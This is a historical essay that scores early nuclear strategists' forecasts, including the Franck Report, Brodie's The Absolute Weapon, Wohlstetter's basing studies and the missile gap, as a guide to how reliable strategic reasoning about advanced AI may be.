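# How well nuclear strategists predicted the nuclear age, and what their record implies for strategic reasoning about advanced AI

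## Who were the nuclear strategists, and how can their predictions be scored?

Nuclear strategy is the study of when states should threaten to use nuclear weapons, how they can keep a rival from using them, how many to build and where to put them. It began in August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, so the theorists who built the field over the next two decades, many of them American civilians, had almost nothing to observe. They relied on armchair strategic theorizing, which means using concepts, models and analogies to reason about how rivals will behave, with little direct evidence.

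AI macrostrategy is reasoning about how advanced AI will change the long-run course of the world, and what states, companies and others should do about it. Most of it concerns situations that have not arisen yet, so its practitioners rely on concepts and analogies, much as the nuclear theorists did. The two are worth comparing mainly because the nuclear arguments are old enough to check. Some are also back in use. The historian Francis Gavin notes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) that analysts increasingly judge new military technologies, including AI, by whether they aid or undermine "stability", a standard that dates from arguments about bombers and missiles in the late 1950s.

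### The theorists and RAND

Much of the early work came out of the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California. RAND started as a joint project of the Air Force and Douglas Aircraft and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. The Air Force funded it but gave it unusual freedom. According to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*, RAND could start its own research and turn down Air Force proposals that did not suit its staff.

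Bernard Brodie (1910–1978) was a political scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis on sea power. In 1946 he edited *The Absolute Weapon*, one of the first books on what the bomb meant for world politics. He was a senior staff member at RAND from 1951 to 1966, according to INFORMS's *Bernard Brodie at RAND*. Albert Wohlstetter (1913–1997), a mathematical logician, led RAND studies of whether American bombers would survive an attack on their bases, and presented the argument to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). Herman Kahn (1922–1983), a physicist, wrote *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) and left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute. He was one of the models for Dr. Strangelove, according to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*.

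Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) was an economist who first came to RAND as a summer visitor in 1957. People usually remember him as a game theorist, and he shared the 2005 Nobel economics prize as one, somewhat to his own surprise. But Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces his idea of stable deterrence to the models of national income he built as a young man. Schelling had asked whether income in those models would settle down after a shock, and in 1958 he analyzed the fear of surprise attack with much the same mathematics.

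The four disagreed. Brodie thought the bomb had left armed forces with almost no useful purpose except preventing war. Wohlstetter thought preventing war would take hard, continuous work. Schelling asked how a state could still bargain with weapons it could not sensibly use.

Soviet secrecy made the shortage of evidence worse. Wohlstetter complained that even the classified information was precarious, and he used the British physicist and Nobel laureate Patrick Blackett to illustrate the danger of working without it. Blackett's 1956 book drew on the public record about nuclear weapons, and he thought it fairly safe to assume that no secret device would upset his analysis. A few pages later he mentioned a report that the Americans could now make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile, and called it unlikely. Within two years it was common knowledge that such missiles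 would carry hydrogen warheads, and his calculations no longer held.

The theorists relied on arithmetic about bombers and bases, economists' models, and recent history in place of evidence. Gavin argues that they misread the history. For instance, they treated Pearl Harbor as an attack that came without a preceding crisis, although Washington had spent months making demands on Japan that both governments understood might lead to war. On some questions the theorists had not even developed a scenario. Schelling remarked in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that novelists had so far been more explicit in print than analysts about how an accidental war might start.

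### The vocabulary

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening consequences that outweigh its gain. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, gives the example of a householder who installs an alarm and puts up a sign advertising it. Compellence is Schelling's word for using threats or limited force to make an opponent start or stop doing something. In 1956, for example, President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt the military operations they had begun after Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal.

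Schelling explained the difference between deterrence and compellence with two cars in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A driver who parks across the road only has to stay there, and the other driver decides whether to collide. To compel the parked driver to move, the other driver has to go so fast that he cannot stop in time. Compellence also needs a deadline and some account of how much compliance is enough, which deterrence can mostly do without.

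Extended deterrence is a promise to use one's own forces, including nuclear ones, to protect an ally. The American commitment to West Berlin, a hundred miles inside East Germany, was an extreme case, because NATO could not have held the city with conventional forces.

A first strike hits the opponent before it has fired, and a second strike is the victim's retaliation with whatever weapons survive. Wohlstetter illustrated the distinction by criticizing an example from the journalist Richard Rovere. Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would first have to survive. Even at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand almost anything short of a direct hit, each would have about one chance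 in a million of surviving. On this argument, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force.

Counterforce means aiming at the opponent's weapons and command posts rather than its cities. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) describes a speech in which General Curtis LeMay, head of the Strategic Air Command, called for immediate attack on 954 targets, including bomber bases, control centers and weapons stores. Counterforce favors whoever shoots first, because a strike on silos can't destroy missiles that have already been launched. It therefore suits pre-emption, which means striking an enemy who seems about to attack. Pre-emption differs from preventive war, which is waged against an enemy who may become dangerous later.

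Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Two states with missile submarines hidden at sea are in this condition, because neither can find and sink all the other's submarines in time. Brodie and two RAND colleagues had recognized part of this idea by 1952, before the first hydrogen bomb test. They concluded that if both sides used hydrogen bombs on cities in large numbers, the result "would not fall short of national suicide for both sides."

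Strategic stability usually means a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, though Gavin shows that writers have never settled on one definition. Schelling's 1958 model dealt with two adversaries who both want peace but grow tempted to attack because each fears the other will. Two bomber fleets parked on open airfields create that temptation, and moving the same weapons to submarines removes most of it. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that merely cutting American and Soviet arsenals might reduce stability, because the types of weapon and their basing had more effect than the totals.

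Escalation control is the idea that signals and restraint could keep a nuclear war limited after it began. Schelling relied on this idea in a memo to President Kennedy during the 1961 Berlin crisis, writing that in any use of nuclear weapons, destroying the target would be incidental to the message it sent to Moscow.

### Four kinds of claim

The theorists made forecasts tied to dates, conditional claims, assumptions about how the opponent thinks, and recommendations. Each type needs a different test, and Wohlstetter's essay contains all four, often in the same paragraph.

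A dated forecast gives an event and a time. For example, Wohlstetter expected that by the 1960s the Soviet Union would develop a significant capability to attack with essentially no warning. We can test this forecast against the capabilities the Soviet Union had in the 1960s.

A conditional claim, such as the argument about the ten bombers, has the form "if X happens, Y will follow." An observer can test it by looking for Y when X occurs, but in nuclear matters X has mostly not occurred, so observers can usually check only the steps between X and Y. For the ten bombers, these are the accuracy and reliability of missiles and the strength of shelters, which engineers can measure without a war. There is much less to measure in a claim about what a government would do after the first bomb had fallen on its territory.

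Assumptions about the opponent often go unstated. Wohlstetter mocked his contemporaries for relying on "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies", meaning attacks that would conveniently give plenty of warning. He asked instead what "any reasonable Russian planning war" would do. That is also an assumption, and it risks mirror imaging, which means assuming that an opponent reasons as the strategist does. Only evidence from the opponent's side can show whether such assumptions are right. During the 1973 Middle East war, for example, the Nixon administration raised its nuclear alert level as a signal. In Texas National Security Review's *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin*, a podcast interview, Gavin says that according to Soviet records Moscow did not pick up the message.

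Advice is the hardest to grade because we can't observe how the Cold War would have gone without it. We can still check whether a government followed the advice, what that cost, whether the factual premises were right and what side effects it had. In 1956 Wohlstetter recommended getting bombers into the air within minutes of an alarm. He saw that this meant responding to false alarms, so he added a procedure called "fail-safe", under which the bombers would fly to a set point and continue only if they received a further order. The Strategic Air Command adopted the procedure, and Soviet officials complained publicly that such flights could start a war by mistake.

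A policy's success does not always show that the theory attached to it was right. Wilson found that Wohlstetter and others used Schelling's idea of stability to justify basing and targeting proposals they had worked out years earlier.

### Rules for a verdict

A claim is a hit if it proved correct, a miss if it proved wrong, and mixed if it was partly correct, as when a forecaster gets the direction right and the date badly wrong. A claim is untestable if we can't check it with the available evidence. It may still be true, but the forecaster gets no credit for it.

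A claim can be scored only if it is specific enough to be wrong. Wohlstetter's statement that deterrence in the 1960s would be "neither inevitable nor impossible", for example, is compatible with nearly anything that could have happened.

The claim must also go beyond what an informed layman of the time would have guessed. Wohlstetter expected two new missiles, Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris, to become very important, and they did. By his own account, though, people were already touting them as the solution to the whole problem of deterrence. His claim that the nuclear balance was precarious is a much better candidate for scoring, because he could name Winston Churchill, Blackett, Raymond Aron and George Kennan among the many who thought otherwise.

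Finally, a prediction has to be tested against evidence that its author did not have. Gavin's earlier essay *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) points out that the strategists built their theories largely on their view of events between 1958 and 1963, the years of the Berlin and Cuban crises. A theory based on the Berlin crisis therefore gets no credit for explaining that crisis.

This report judges claims rather than people, partly because the people were inconsistent. Schelling recommended arms control to reduce the risk of an unwanted war at about the same time as he was working out how to exploit that risk in a crisis. Gavin thinks Schelling never reconciled the two. Anyone scoring Schelling's work as a whole could therefore judge him right whatever happened.

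Even with these rules, a tally of hits and misses is hard to interpret, partly because a theory can change the outcome it predicts. If a strategist warns that bombers are vulnerable and the Air Force then protects them, the attack may never come, and a sound but self-defeating warning will look like a false alarm. A mistaken warning can also come true, if a government arms against an imagined threat and so provokes a real one.

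The other problem is that famous claims are not a random sample. Readers remember a claim because it was striking, influenced policy, or later looked prescient, and they forget hundreds of duller ones. The share of famous claims that held up is therefore a poor estimate of how well the method works. Some of Wohlstetter's colleagues carried out a fairer test on a narrower subject by reviewing early claims about the cost, performance and delivery dates of missiles and aircraft. The errors were large and almost always optimistic. The estimated cost of one missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to about $2 million in 1957.

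### The evidence and its weak points

The declassified American record is the richest source, and includes war plans, targeting directives, intelligence estimates and papers that reached the president. In a 1949 report, a military panel under General H. R. Harmon reviewed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 75 Soviet cities and concluded that even a perfect attack would not by itself bring about surrender. Burr includes the report in his collection, but notes that important records remain secret, including those on how Pentagon civilians gained some control over the war plans in the 1980s.

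*Rethinking the Bomb* also cautions that officials often released papers only with heavy redactions, that presidents vented in private, and that public speeches on nuclear policy were often signals to allies or adversaries. A war plan also does not show what a president would have ordered. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, told the historian David Rosenberg that the president's own views and intentions determined nuclear strategy, whatever the planning documents contained. Intelligence estimates record what Washington believed about Soviet forces, which may differ greatly from what the Soviet Union had.

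Soviet technical papers can correct some of those estimates, on the number, accuracy and readiness of missiles. But nobody can tell from a missile's accuracy when the leadership would have fired it. Interviews with former Soviet officers reveal more about intentions, though they rely on memory and can be distorted by hindsight and each man's wish to look sensible.

The theorists' own writings also need careful reading, because many were arguing for a policy. Robert Jervis, a leading theorist of the next generation, said in 2018 that in his best-known nuclear books he had been "trying to persuade as well as analyze."

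Further declassification will not fully settle the most important claims, which explain why a war did not happen by citing things nobody can observe directly, such as fear and resolve. Archives may show that a leader considered attacking and held back, but they will seldom show whether the leader would have held back anyway.

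## What did the first theorists foresee in 1945 and 1946?

The first forecasts came from scientists who had helped build the bomb. In June 1945, eight weeks before Hiroshima, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, wrote a secret report on how the bomb would affect world politics. The physicist James Franck chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that without an international agreement, a nuclear arms race would start no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb.

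The committee considered three ways the United States might stay safe on its own. It thought secrecy would work for only a few years, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940 and could retrace the American steps. Trying to control the world's uranium would probably fail too, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and very likely had some. The committee thought that building more bombs than anyone else might make an attack more likely, because a rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first.

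Much of this proved correct. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a crash program under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, which found its uranium at home and in Eastern Europe. But the committee was wrong to think that if the Americans kept the bomb hidden, other countries would join the race late and reluctantly, working from guesswork. The Soviet Union already had a bomb project and spies inside the American one. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had guessed better. According to Borghi's *Political Authority or Atomic Celebrity* (2019), Bohr's correspondence with the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had convinced him that Moscow knew of the American work and had begun its own.

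The committee was weakest on what to do if no agreement came. The only other protection it saw was to scatter American cities and industry until no 500 square miles of the country was worth attacking. It gave little weight to retaliation, because the United States would have to deliver its bombs by air against an enemy who might be spread over a vast territory. The United States got neither an agreement nor scattered cities, yet it has not suffered a nuclear attack. This is evidence against the committee's claim that only those two measures could protect the country, though luck could also explain it.

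In *The Implications of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations* (November 1945), the economist Jacob Viner drew a different conclusion from much the same facts. He agreed that cities had no real defense. But according to Stanford slides on the paper, he also saw that atomic bombs are little use against other atomic bombs, and he expected governments to keep theirs in more than one place. A country that had lost its cities could then still destroy the attacker's, so striking first would gain much less than nearly everyone supposed.

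### Brodie's argument, step by step

Bernard Brodie, then at Yale, credited Viner with the point about surprise and built a military policy on it. The argument fills the first two chapters of *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues. Brodie worked without secret data, relying on newspapers, the experience of the recent war and the Smyth Report, the American government's account of the bomb project, published in August 1945.

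He estimated from Hiroshima and Nagasaki that one to ten bombs would destroy any city in the world, including New York with its 365 square miles. A defense would therefore have to stop almost every bomb, and wartime experience suggested that it would not. On August 28, 1944, the best day of the campaign against the German V-1 flying bomb, the British shot down 97 of the 101 that approached. The other four reached London, which would have been a catastrophe if they had been atomic bombs.

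The bomb's designers agreed with Brodie about this, but President Truman and Admiral Nimitz had both said publicly that every new weapon eventually meets a counter. Brodie's claim has held, since in eighty years nobody has built a defense that could protect a country's cities against a large missile attack. A Hoover Institution commentary objects that the book generalized from two flimsy cities that had taken no precautions, and that a bomb of that size may do little to a hardened target. The second objection is true of missile silos and command bunkers, and Brodie wanted the retaliatory force underground for much the same reason. But his claim was about cities, which remain vulnerable.

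Brodie was less reliable on range. He pointed out that a bomber carrying one atomic bomb did not need to return, which more than doubled the distance it could cover. He also noted that in November 1945 a stripped-down B-29 had flown almost 8,200 miles nonstop from Guam to Washington. He concluded that any great power could already destroy any other's cities from its own territory. This was right for the missile age but premature in the 1940s, and the US Air Force kept relying on overseas bases through the 1950s.

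Brodie also argued that if 2,000 bombs were enough to wreck either side's economy, it would matter little that one side had 6,000. He deserves only modest credit for the idea, since Time's *Atomic Age* had stated that 500 bombs would be as decisive as 50,000. His less obvious point was that governments would not stop when they had enough, because they could never be sure how many that was and would want the political prestige of a lead. The American and Soviet stockpiles each eventually passed 30,000 warheads.

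The argument that extra bombs are wasted holds only if their owner can't use them to destroy the other side's bombs. Brodie noted this exception but didn't develop it much, partly because he thought bombs were too scarce to use on anything much smaller than a city.

His worst mistake was to expect that, for at least fifteen or twenty years, bombs would be so scarce that their owners would have to choose targets rigorously and would not normally waste them on ships at sea or isolated factories. He was right that the world had plenty of uranium, and roughly right about production. He suggested that a great power might have 5,000 bombs after ten or fifteen years, and the American stockpile passed that figure in 1957. But by 1960 the United States had about 18,000 warheads, including depth charges and artillery shells. Borghi finds that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the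 laboratory that designed the bomb, was advocating small battlefield weapons as early as 1948.

Brodie assumed that physics set a high minimum for a bomb's explosive power, because a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of uranium or plutonium. Designers soon learned to use less of the material and to make much weaker bombs. He also thought the mechanism would always be massive, but by the 1960s the US Army had a nuclear demolition charge that one soldier could carry on his back.

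Brodie also underestimated how powerful bombs could become. He was right that the radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the energy released, so a bomb needs a thousand times the energy to reach ten times as far. This helps explain why both sides later came to prefer several smaller warheads to one huge one. But he also doubted that an enormous increase in power would come "either soon or later." The first full test of a hydrogen device, in 1952, released roughly 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Government scientists had been discussing such a weapon in secret reports since at least September 1945, as Borghi recounts, but an outsider with the Smyth Report could not have known how seriously they were considering it.

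A country that can't defend its cities or gain safety through superior numbers can still make an attack not worth launching. In his chapter *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) argued that an aggressor who met retaliation would suffer more destruction in victory than any defeated nation had ever suffered. He thought a good chance of retaliation, or even the attacker's belief in one, would be enough to deter an attack. The main job of the American military had been to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

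He then described the force this would require. It would be spread across many reservations, underground where possible and isolated from the rest of the country, with its own communications and a commander free to act if the capital was destroyed. He added that a fleet with atomic bombs, hidden at sea, would give an aggressor one more reason to hesitate. This description closely resembles the missile silos and submarines of the 1960s, and it counts as a correct prediction. It is much harder to determine whether such forces are the reason no attack came.

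Gavin notes that Brodie did not at first connect stability with forces that could survive an attack, but Brodie's 1946 chapter comes closer to making that connection than this suggests. He wrote there that reducing vulnerability reduces an aggressor's temptation, and that reducing vulnerability was largely a matter of preserving striking power. He underrated how hard it would be to preserve that power. He thought it unlikely that any aggressor could count on destroying all the victim's bombs in one blow, and Wohlstetter spent much of the 1950s attacking that kind of confidence.

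American troops were fighting in Korea by July 1950, less than five years after Brodie's sweeping remark that armed forces could now have "almost no other useful purpose" than averting war. The Korean War also undermined his more precise claim that one could almost rule out war between two great powers when both knew that only one of them had the bomb in quantity, unless the weaker was directly attacked. China had no bomb when it sent its army against the Americans that autumn. Brodie can be defended on the grounds that China was not yet a great power, or that it felt directly threatened, but he gave no hint that exceptions to his rule would arise so easily.

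William Borden, a former bomber pilot, took up the problem that Brodie had mostly set aside. In *There Will Be No Time*, also from 1946, he argued that rockets with atomic warheads would decide the next great war, and that the attacker would aim them first at the other side's means of retaliation. The attacker could leave cities until later, because a country that had lost its bombs could no longer protect them. Borden was right about rockets, though they took more than a decade to arrive. He was also right that planners would make the enemy's forces a high priority, as LeMay did. But he thought another great war was almost inevitable without world government, and that prediction has not come true.

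Within about fifteen months of Hiroshima, one writer had explained why the threat of retaliation would deter an attack, and another had explained how an attacker might try to prevent retaliation. Strategists argued over the balance between the two for the next forty years.

### When would the Soviet Union have a bomb?

The early writers gave dates for the end of the American nuclear monopoly. It ended when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

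| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | Three or four years after the first American demonstration |
| James Chadwick, chief British adviser on the bomb, in Time | Soon after Hiroshima | Five years, for any nation with the raw materials |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | Late 1945 | A problem for "our grandchildren" |
| Brodie and colleagues | February 1946 | Production in quantity within five to ten years |
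| Central Intelligence Agency | July 1949 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The Franck committee was almost exactly right, and Chadwick's forecast was about a year too late. Brodie was also right, because he was forecasting production in quantity, which the Soviet Union reached in the early 1950s. Groves was wrong by decades. Weeks before the first Soviet test in 1949, the CIA ruled out a test that year.

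Groves knew more about building atomic bombs than almost anyone. He granted that the Soviet Union had first-rate scientists, but said that engineering was the hard part and that the Soviets lacked the talent and industrial laboratories for it. He also believed that the United States and Britain had secured most of the world's good uranium ore.

Against the engineering argument, Brodie wrote that the most valuable secret was that the bomb worked, and that the Americans had revealed it on August 6, 1945. The Smyth Report then disclosed that they had tried five ways of making the explosive material and that all five had succeeded. A second country could put its best people on just one, probably plutonium, at less than half the cost. The Americans had needed about three and a half years without knowing that success was possible. Brodie called it "ethnocentric smugness" to suppose that another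 great nation would need twenty or thirty.

Brodie expected the Soviet Union to get uranium ore from the Joachimsthal mines in Czechoslovakia, although the Czechoslovak foreign minister had just assured the United Nations that none of it would be used for destructive purposes. The ore did go to the Soviet program. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, as Brodie would have advised.

The accurate forecasters started from the one case on record, the American project, and asked how long a competent country would need if it knew from the start that a bomb could be built. Groves and those who agreed with him started from an impression of Soviet backwardness. The CIA had almost no information from inside the Soviet program, and its forecast was no more accurate than the Franck committee's, despite four more years of watching from outside.

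But the scientists were partly lucky. None of these forecasts accounted for espionage, and the device tested in 1949 was a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb, built from stolen plans. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without it, the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, in which case Chadwick's forecast would have been the most accurate and Groves's would still have been far off.

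### Was international control the only way out?

Many of the scientists thought all this pointed to one remedy, international control. Franck and colleagues proposed that an international board either ration uranium ore or keep exact accounts of every pound mined. They were confident that governments would want such controls, because every great power would dread the destruction of its cities. They thought only a lack of trust could stand in the way.

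Frederick Dunn, who directed the Yale institute where Brodie worked, argued in the introduction to *The Absolute Weapon* that the more completely the world disarmed, the more a country could gain by cheating. If no one else had nuclear weapons, a few hidden bombs would amount to a monopoly, so inspection would have to be nearly infallible. Dunn proposed backing any treaty with the threat of instant retaliation, so that the winner of a nuclear war would be left with only ruins. Deterrence would thus support arms control, an idea that Schelling and others developed fifteen years later.

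In early 1946 the American government tried another solution. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, appointed a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal. Oppenheimer, the board's only physicist, dominated its discussions. The board concluded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that inspection alone would fail, because it would take a very large number of inspectors and few good scientists would want to spend their careers on police work. The board proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own or run the world's uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. The authority would spread the plants among countries so that none could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil.

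Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added punishment for violators, removed the Soviet veto over that punishment, and insisted on regular on-site inspections, while the United States would keep its bombs for the time being. The talks failed, and Borghi holds that Baruch's changes doomed them. According to Lilienthal's journal, Oppenheimer had correctly predicted in private that Moscow would refuse, that Washington would treat the refusal as proof of warlike intentions, and that those who wanted the United States on a war footing would get their way.

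It is much less clear that a better offer would have succeeded. Oppenheimer came to doubt it, because the close cooperation his plan required would have contradicted the Soviet doctrine that conflict with capitalism was inevitable. Viner had thought from the start that neither of the two strongest states would give up its vital interests to a world authority.

The Soviet record supports the same conclusion. Stalin ordered the crash program on August 20, 1945, almost ten months before Baruch spoke. In June 1946 Moscow made a counterproposal to ban and destroy all atomic bombs first and work out controls afterward, which would have disarmed the United States while the Soviet project went on. A government can build a bomb and still bargain over it, and nobody ever offered Stalin the original plan without Baruch's amendments, so we can't be certain he would have refused it. But there is little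 sign that he would have given up a bomb of his own for any plan that left the Americans ahead in knowledge.

The scientists correctly predicted that a failure to agree would bring an arms race, but they were wrong to think that dread of the bomb would make every government want to get rid of it. Stalin seems to have concluded from Hiroshima that he needed a bomb quickly. The Franck committee had assumed that he would reason as its members did, an early case of mirror imaging.

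## Was the nuclear balance as fragile as Wohlstetter and his successors said?

In the summer of 1951, RAND began to study where the US Air Force should base its bombers. Wohlstetter, who led the work, found that a surprise attack might come close to destroying a country's means of retaliation in one blow. Brodie had thought such destruction unlikely. Wohlstetter's claim that the nuclear balance was precarious grew out of this study, and in the 1970s others made a similar claim about American missiles. Anyone could check the reasoning at the time, but the Soviet numbers behind it stayed secret for decades.

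### The basing study

Wohlstetter's team studied the force the Air Force planned to have in 1956. It consisted mainly of about 1,600 B-47 bombers, which could hit a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refueling. Even the closest American home bases were 3,300 miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. The Air Force therefore planned to move the bombers to about 70 overseas bases once a war began.

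Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, compared bases by four distances: to the targets, to the best entry points through Soviet defenses, to supplies in the United States, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers would attack. A base close to the Soviet Union was near the targets and entry points, but also near the Soviet airfields. Flying every mission from the United States with aerial tankers would avoid this problem, but would cost about three times as much as a bombing campaign that refueled on the ground.

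In the most striking results, a single mass raid with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers on the ground at their American bases. With adequate warning, the loss fell below 20 percent, because crews could fly the bombers away. The planned overseas bases were more vulnerable. Five-sixths of them were within 100 miles of the sea, and most would get too little warning to evacuate.

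The team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and landing them overseas only briefly to refuel. It also wanted more radar and an evacuation order that would go out automatically when radar picked up enough unidentified aircraft, even if this caused two or three false alarms a year. The Air Force brought many bombers home and used its overseas bases mainly for refueling, though not entirely because of the study, since it had already started doing this.

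The results depended on how many bombs the Soviet Union could deliver, and the team admitted that it had "no reliable knowledge" of what Soviet capabilities would be in 1956. It calculated what would happen if the Soviet Union had a certain force, but others had to establish whether it did.

RAND's follow-up study, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), made the general argument more sharply. It found that even if American forces were larger and better than the Soviet force before an attack, the attack would leave them nearly powerless. Building more bombers would not solve this. A large but unprotected force could even invite an attack, because the enemy could win only by shooting first. RAND proposed some fifty protective measures, which together would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defense.

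### Six hurdles

In "The Delicate Balance of Terror", which *Foreign Affairs* published in shortened form in January 1959, Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliating force has to clear and gave examples of how it might fail at each.

| Hurdle | Example |
|---|---|
| Operate in peacetime safely and at a bearable cost | Many people believed that a third of the bombers were always in the air. In 1956 the average bomber flew about 4 percent of the time. |
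| Survive the attack | One $16 million missile might destroy an unprotected bomber squadron that cost half a billion dollars over five years. |
| Decide to retaliate and send the order | Submarines are hard to find, but an attacker could jam their communications or destroy the command centers. |
| Reach enemy territory with enough fuel | Most American bombers of the early 1960s would still need to land overseas, or have their tankers do so. |
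| Get past the enemy's defenses | Small missiles are easy to hide or move, but have little room for decoys. |
| Destroy the target | Five half-megaton bombs might kill half the people in a city of 900,000. With strong shelters, it would take about 60. |

Losses compound from one hurdle to the next. If 80 percent of a force got past each of the five wartime hurdles, only about a third would get past all of them. Solving one problem could also worsen another, as when the high cost of protecting each bomber left too few to overwhelm the enemy's defenses.

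Some of the hurdles turned out lower than Wohlstetter feared. The Soviet Union never built a nationwide missile defense, and most people in its cities never had strong shelters. Once the United States had missiles in submarines and underground silos, a warhead that survived a Soviet first strike, and whose crew received the order to launch, would very probably reach its target.

Wohlstetter thought the worst case was a standoff in which each side was tempted to strike first, like a gunfight in a Western. Schelling analyzed the same temptation. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, so Wohlstetter thought its leaders might accept smaller losses if the alternative looked worse, such as a disastrous defeat in a regional war, a revolt spreading through Eastern Europe, or an American attack they believed was coming.

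For the same reason, Wohlstetter opposed the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was about to place in Europe. They would be unprotected and within easy Soviet reach, so they could be used in a first strike but probably would not survive a Soviet attack to retaliate. Moscow might therefore reasonably take them for first-strike weapons. Washington deployed them anyway, then agreed to remove the Jupiters in Turkey as part of the settlement of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis.

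Some readers took a simpler lesson from the article. In an editorial praising Wohlstetter, *Air Force* magazine concluded that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming", although he had argued that the number of bombers before an attack was a poor guide to how many would survive it.

### Blackett's objection

Patrick Blackett, whose 1956 book Wohlstetter had criticized, replied in the magazine *Encounter* in April 1961. *Nuclear Deterrence by Bluff* (1962) quotes the passage in which he complained that Wohlstetter and others offered no convincing evidence that the Soviet Union could achieve a "near 100 per cent effective first strike". Anything less would leave the United States with some bombs to drop on Soviet cities.

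Basrur (2014), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, sets out the rest of Blackett's case. An attack on that scale would take large preparations, such as readying civil defense for the counterattack, and the Soviet Union could not be confident that American intelligence would miss them all. Blackett also drew the opposite lesson from the 20 million Soviet war dead. He argued that a country that had suffered such losses would be very unlikely to take any avoidable risk of suffering them again. He thought that even an attacker five times as strong as its victim would be deterred. He had helped to found operational research, the use of mathematics to plan military operations, and he doubted that any model resembled a real operation closely enough for its results to be trusted.

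Wohlstetter had already replied to much of this in his essay. He warned against confusing the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's. Americans might not know how accurate Soviet missiles were, but Soviet planners would, and they could choose when to attack. RAND had also pointed out in its 1956 study that uncertainty does not always deter. In 1941, Japanese planners debated whether the odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60–40 or 40–60. They mostly accepted the lower odds, and Japan still attacked.

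Blackett and Wohlstetter disagreed most about the word "avoidable". Blackett had in mind a government that could stay at peace by doing nothing. Wohlstetter worried about one that expected war anyway, for which waiting was also risky. Neither had evidence from Moscow about which description fit the Soviet government.

Basrur tests the two positions against later confrontations and sides with Blackett. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the United States had about 22,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 2,500, most of which could not have reached America. President Kennedy discussed a nuclear first strike but decided against it because nobody could promise him that the war would stay limited. In 1969, Soviet leaders discussed attacking China's tiny arsenal after border clashes, but they also decided against it.

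This is fairly good evidence that leaders are deterred by much less than the certain catastrophe Wohlstetter wanted to threaten them with, but weaker evidence that vulnerability does not matter. The stronger side does not seem to have believed in any of these cases that a nuclear attack on itself was imminent, which was the situation that worried Wohlstetter most. Some of the cases are also weak examples of deterrence. Basrur counts American restraint toward China in 1964 as a success for deterrence, but grants that President Johnson never came close to ordering an attack.

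### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Wohlstetter's warning about the 1960s also depended on the Soviet Union having a force large enough to carry out the attack, and American intelligence twice reported that it soon would.

The first scare started at an air display in 1955. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, Soviet pilots apparently flew the same ten bombers past the stand several times in different formations. American analysts concluded that at least 20 were in service and that there might be 40 in all, and they overestimated Soviet bomber production for several years. In 1956, RAND's staff credited the Soviet Union with less than the official estimates did and believed they were being careful, but those estimates were too high, so RAND's assumptions were less cautious than they seemed.

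The missile gap followed the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. According to a declassified CIA briefing, forecasts of Soviet intercontinental missiles for mid-1961 ranged from 50, by the Army and Navy, to 200, by the Air Force. For mid-1963, they ranged from 200 to 700, with the CIA at 400.

In September 1961, with much better coverage of the suspected missile sites, the agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. They explained the change in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an intelligence estimate that the State Department later published. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and estimated about 50. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the true number at four.

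The CIA's own history, *What was the Missile Gap?*, calls the early estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile before the United States did, and could have built many more. The analysts wrongly assumed that it would want as many as possible, as soon as possible. In their 1961 estimate, analysts concluded that the first model was probably too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Soviet leaders had built only a few and waited for a better one. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had put up 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe.

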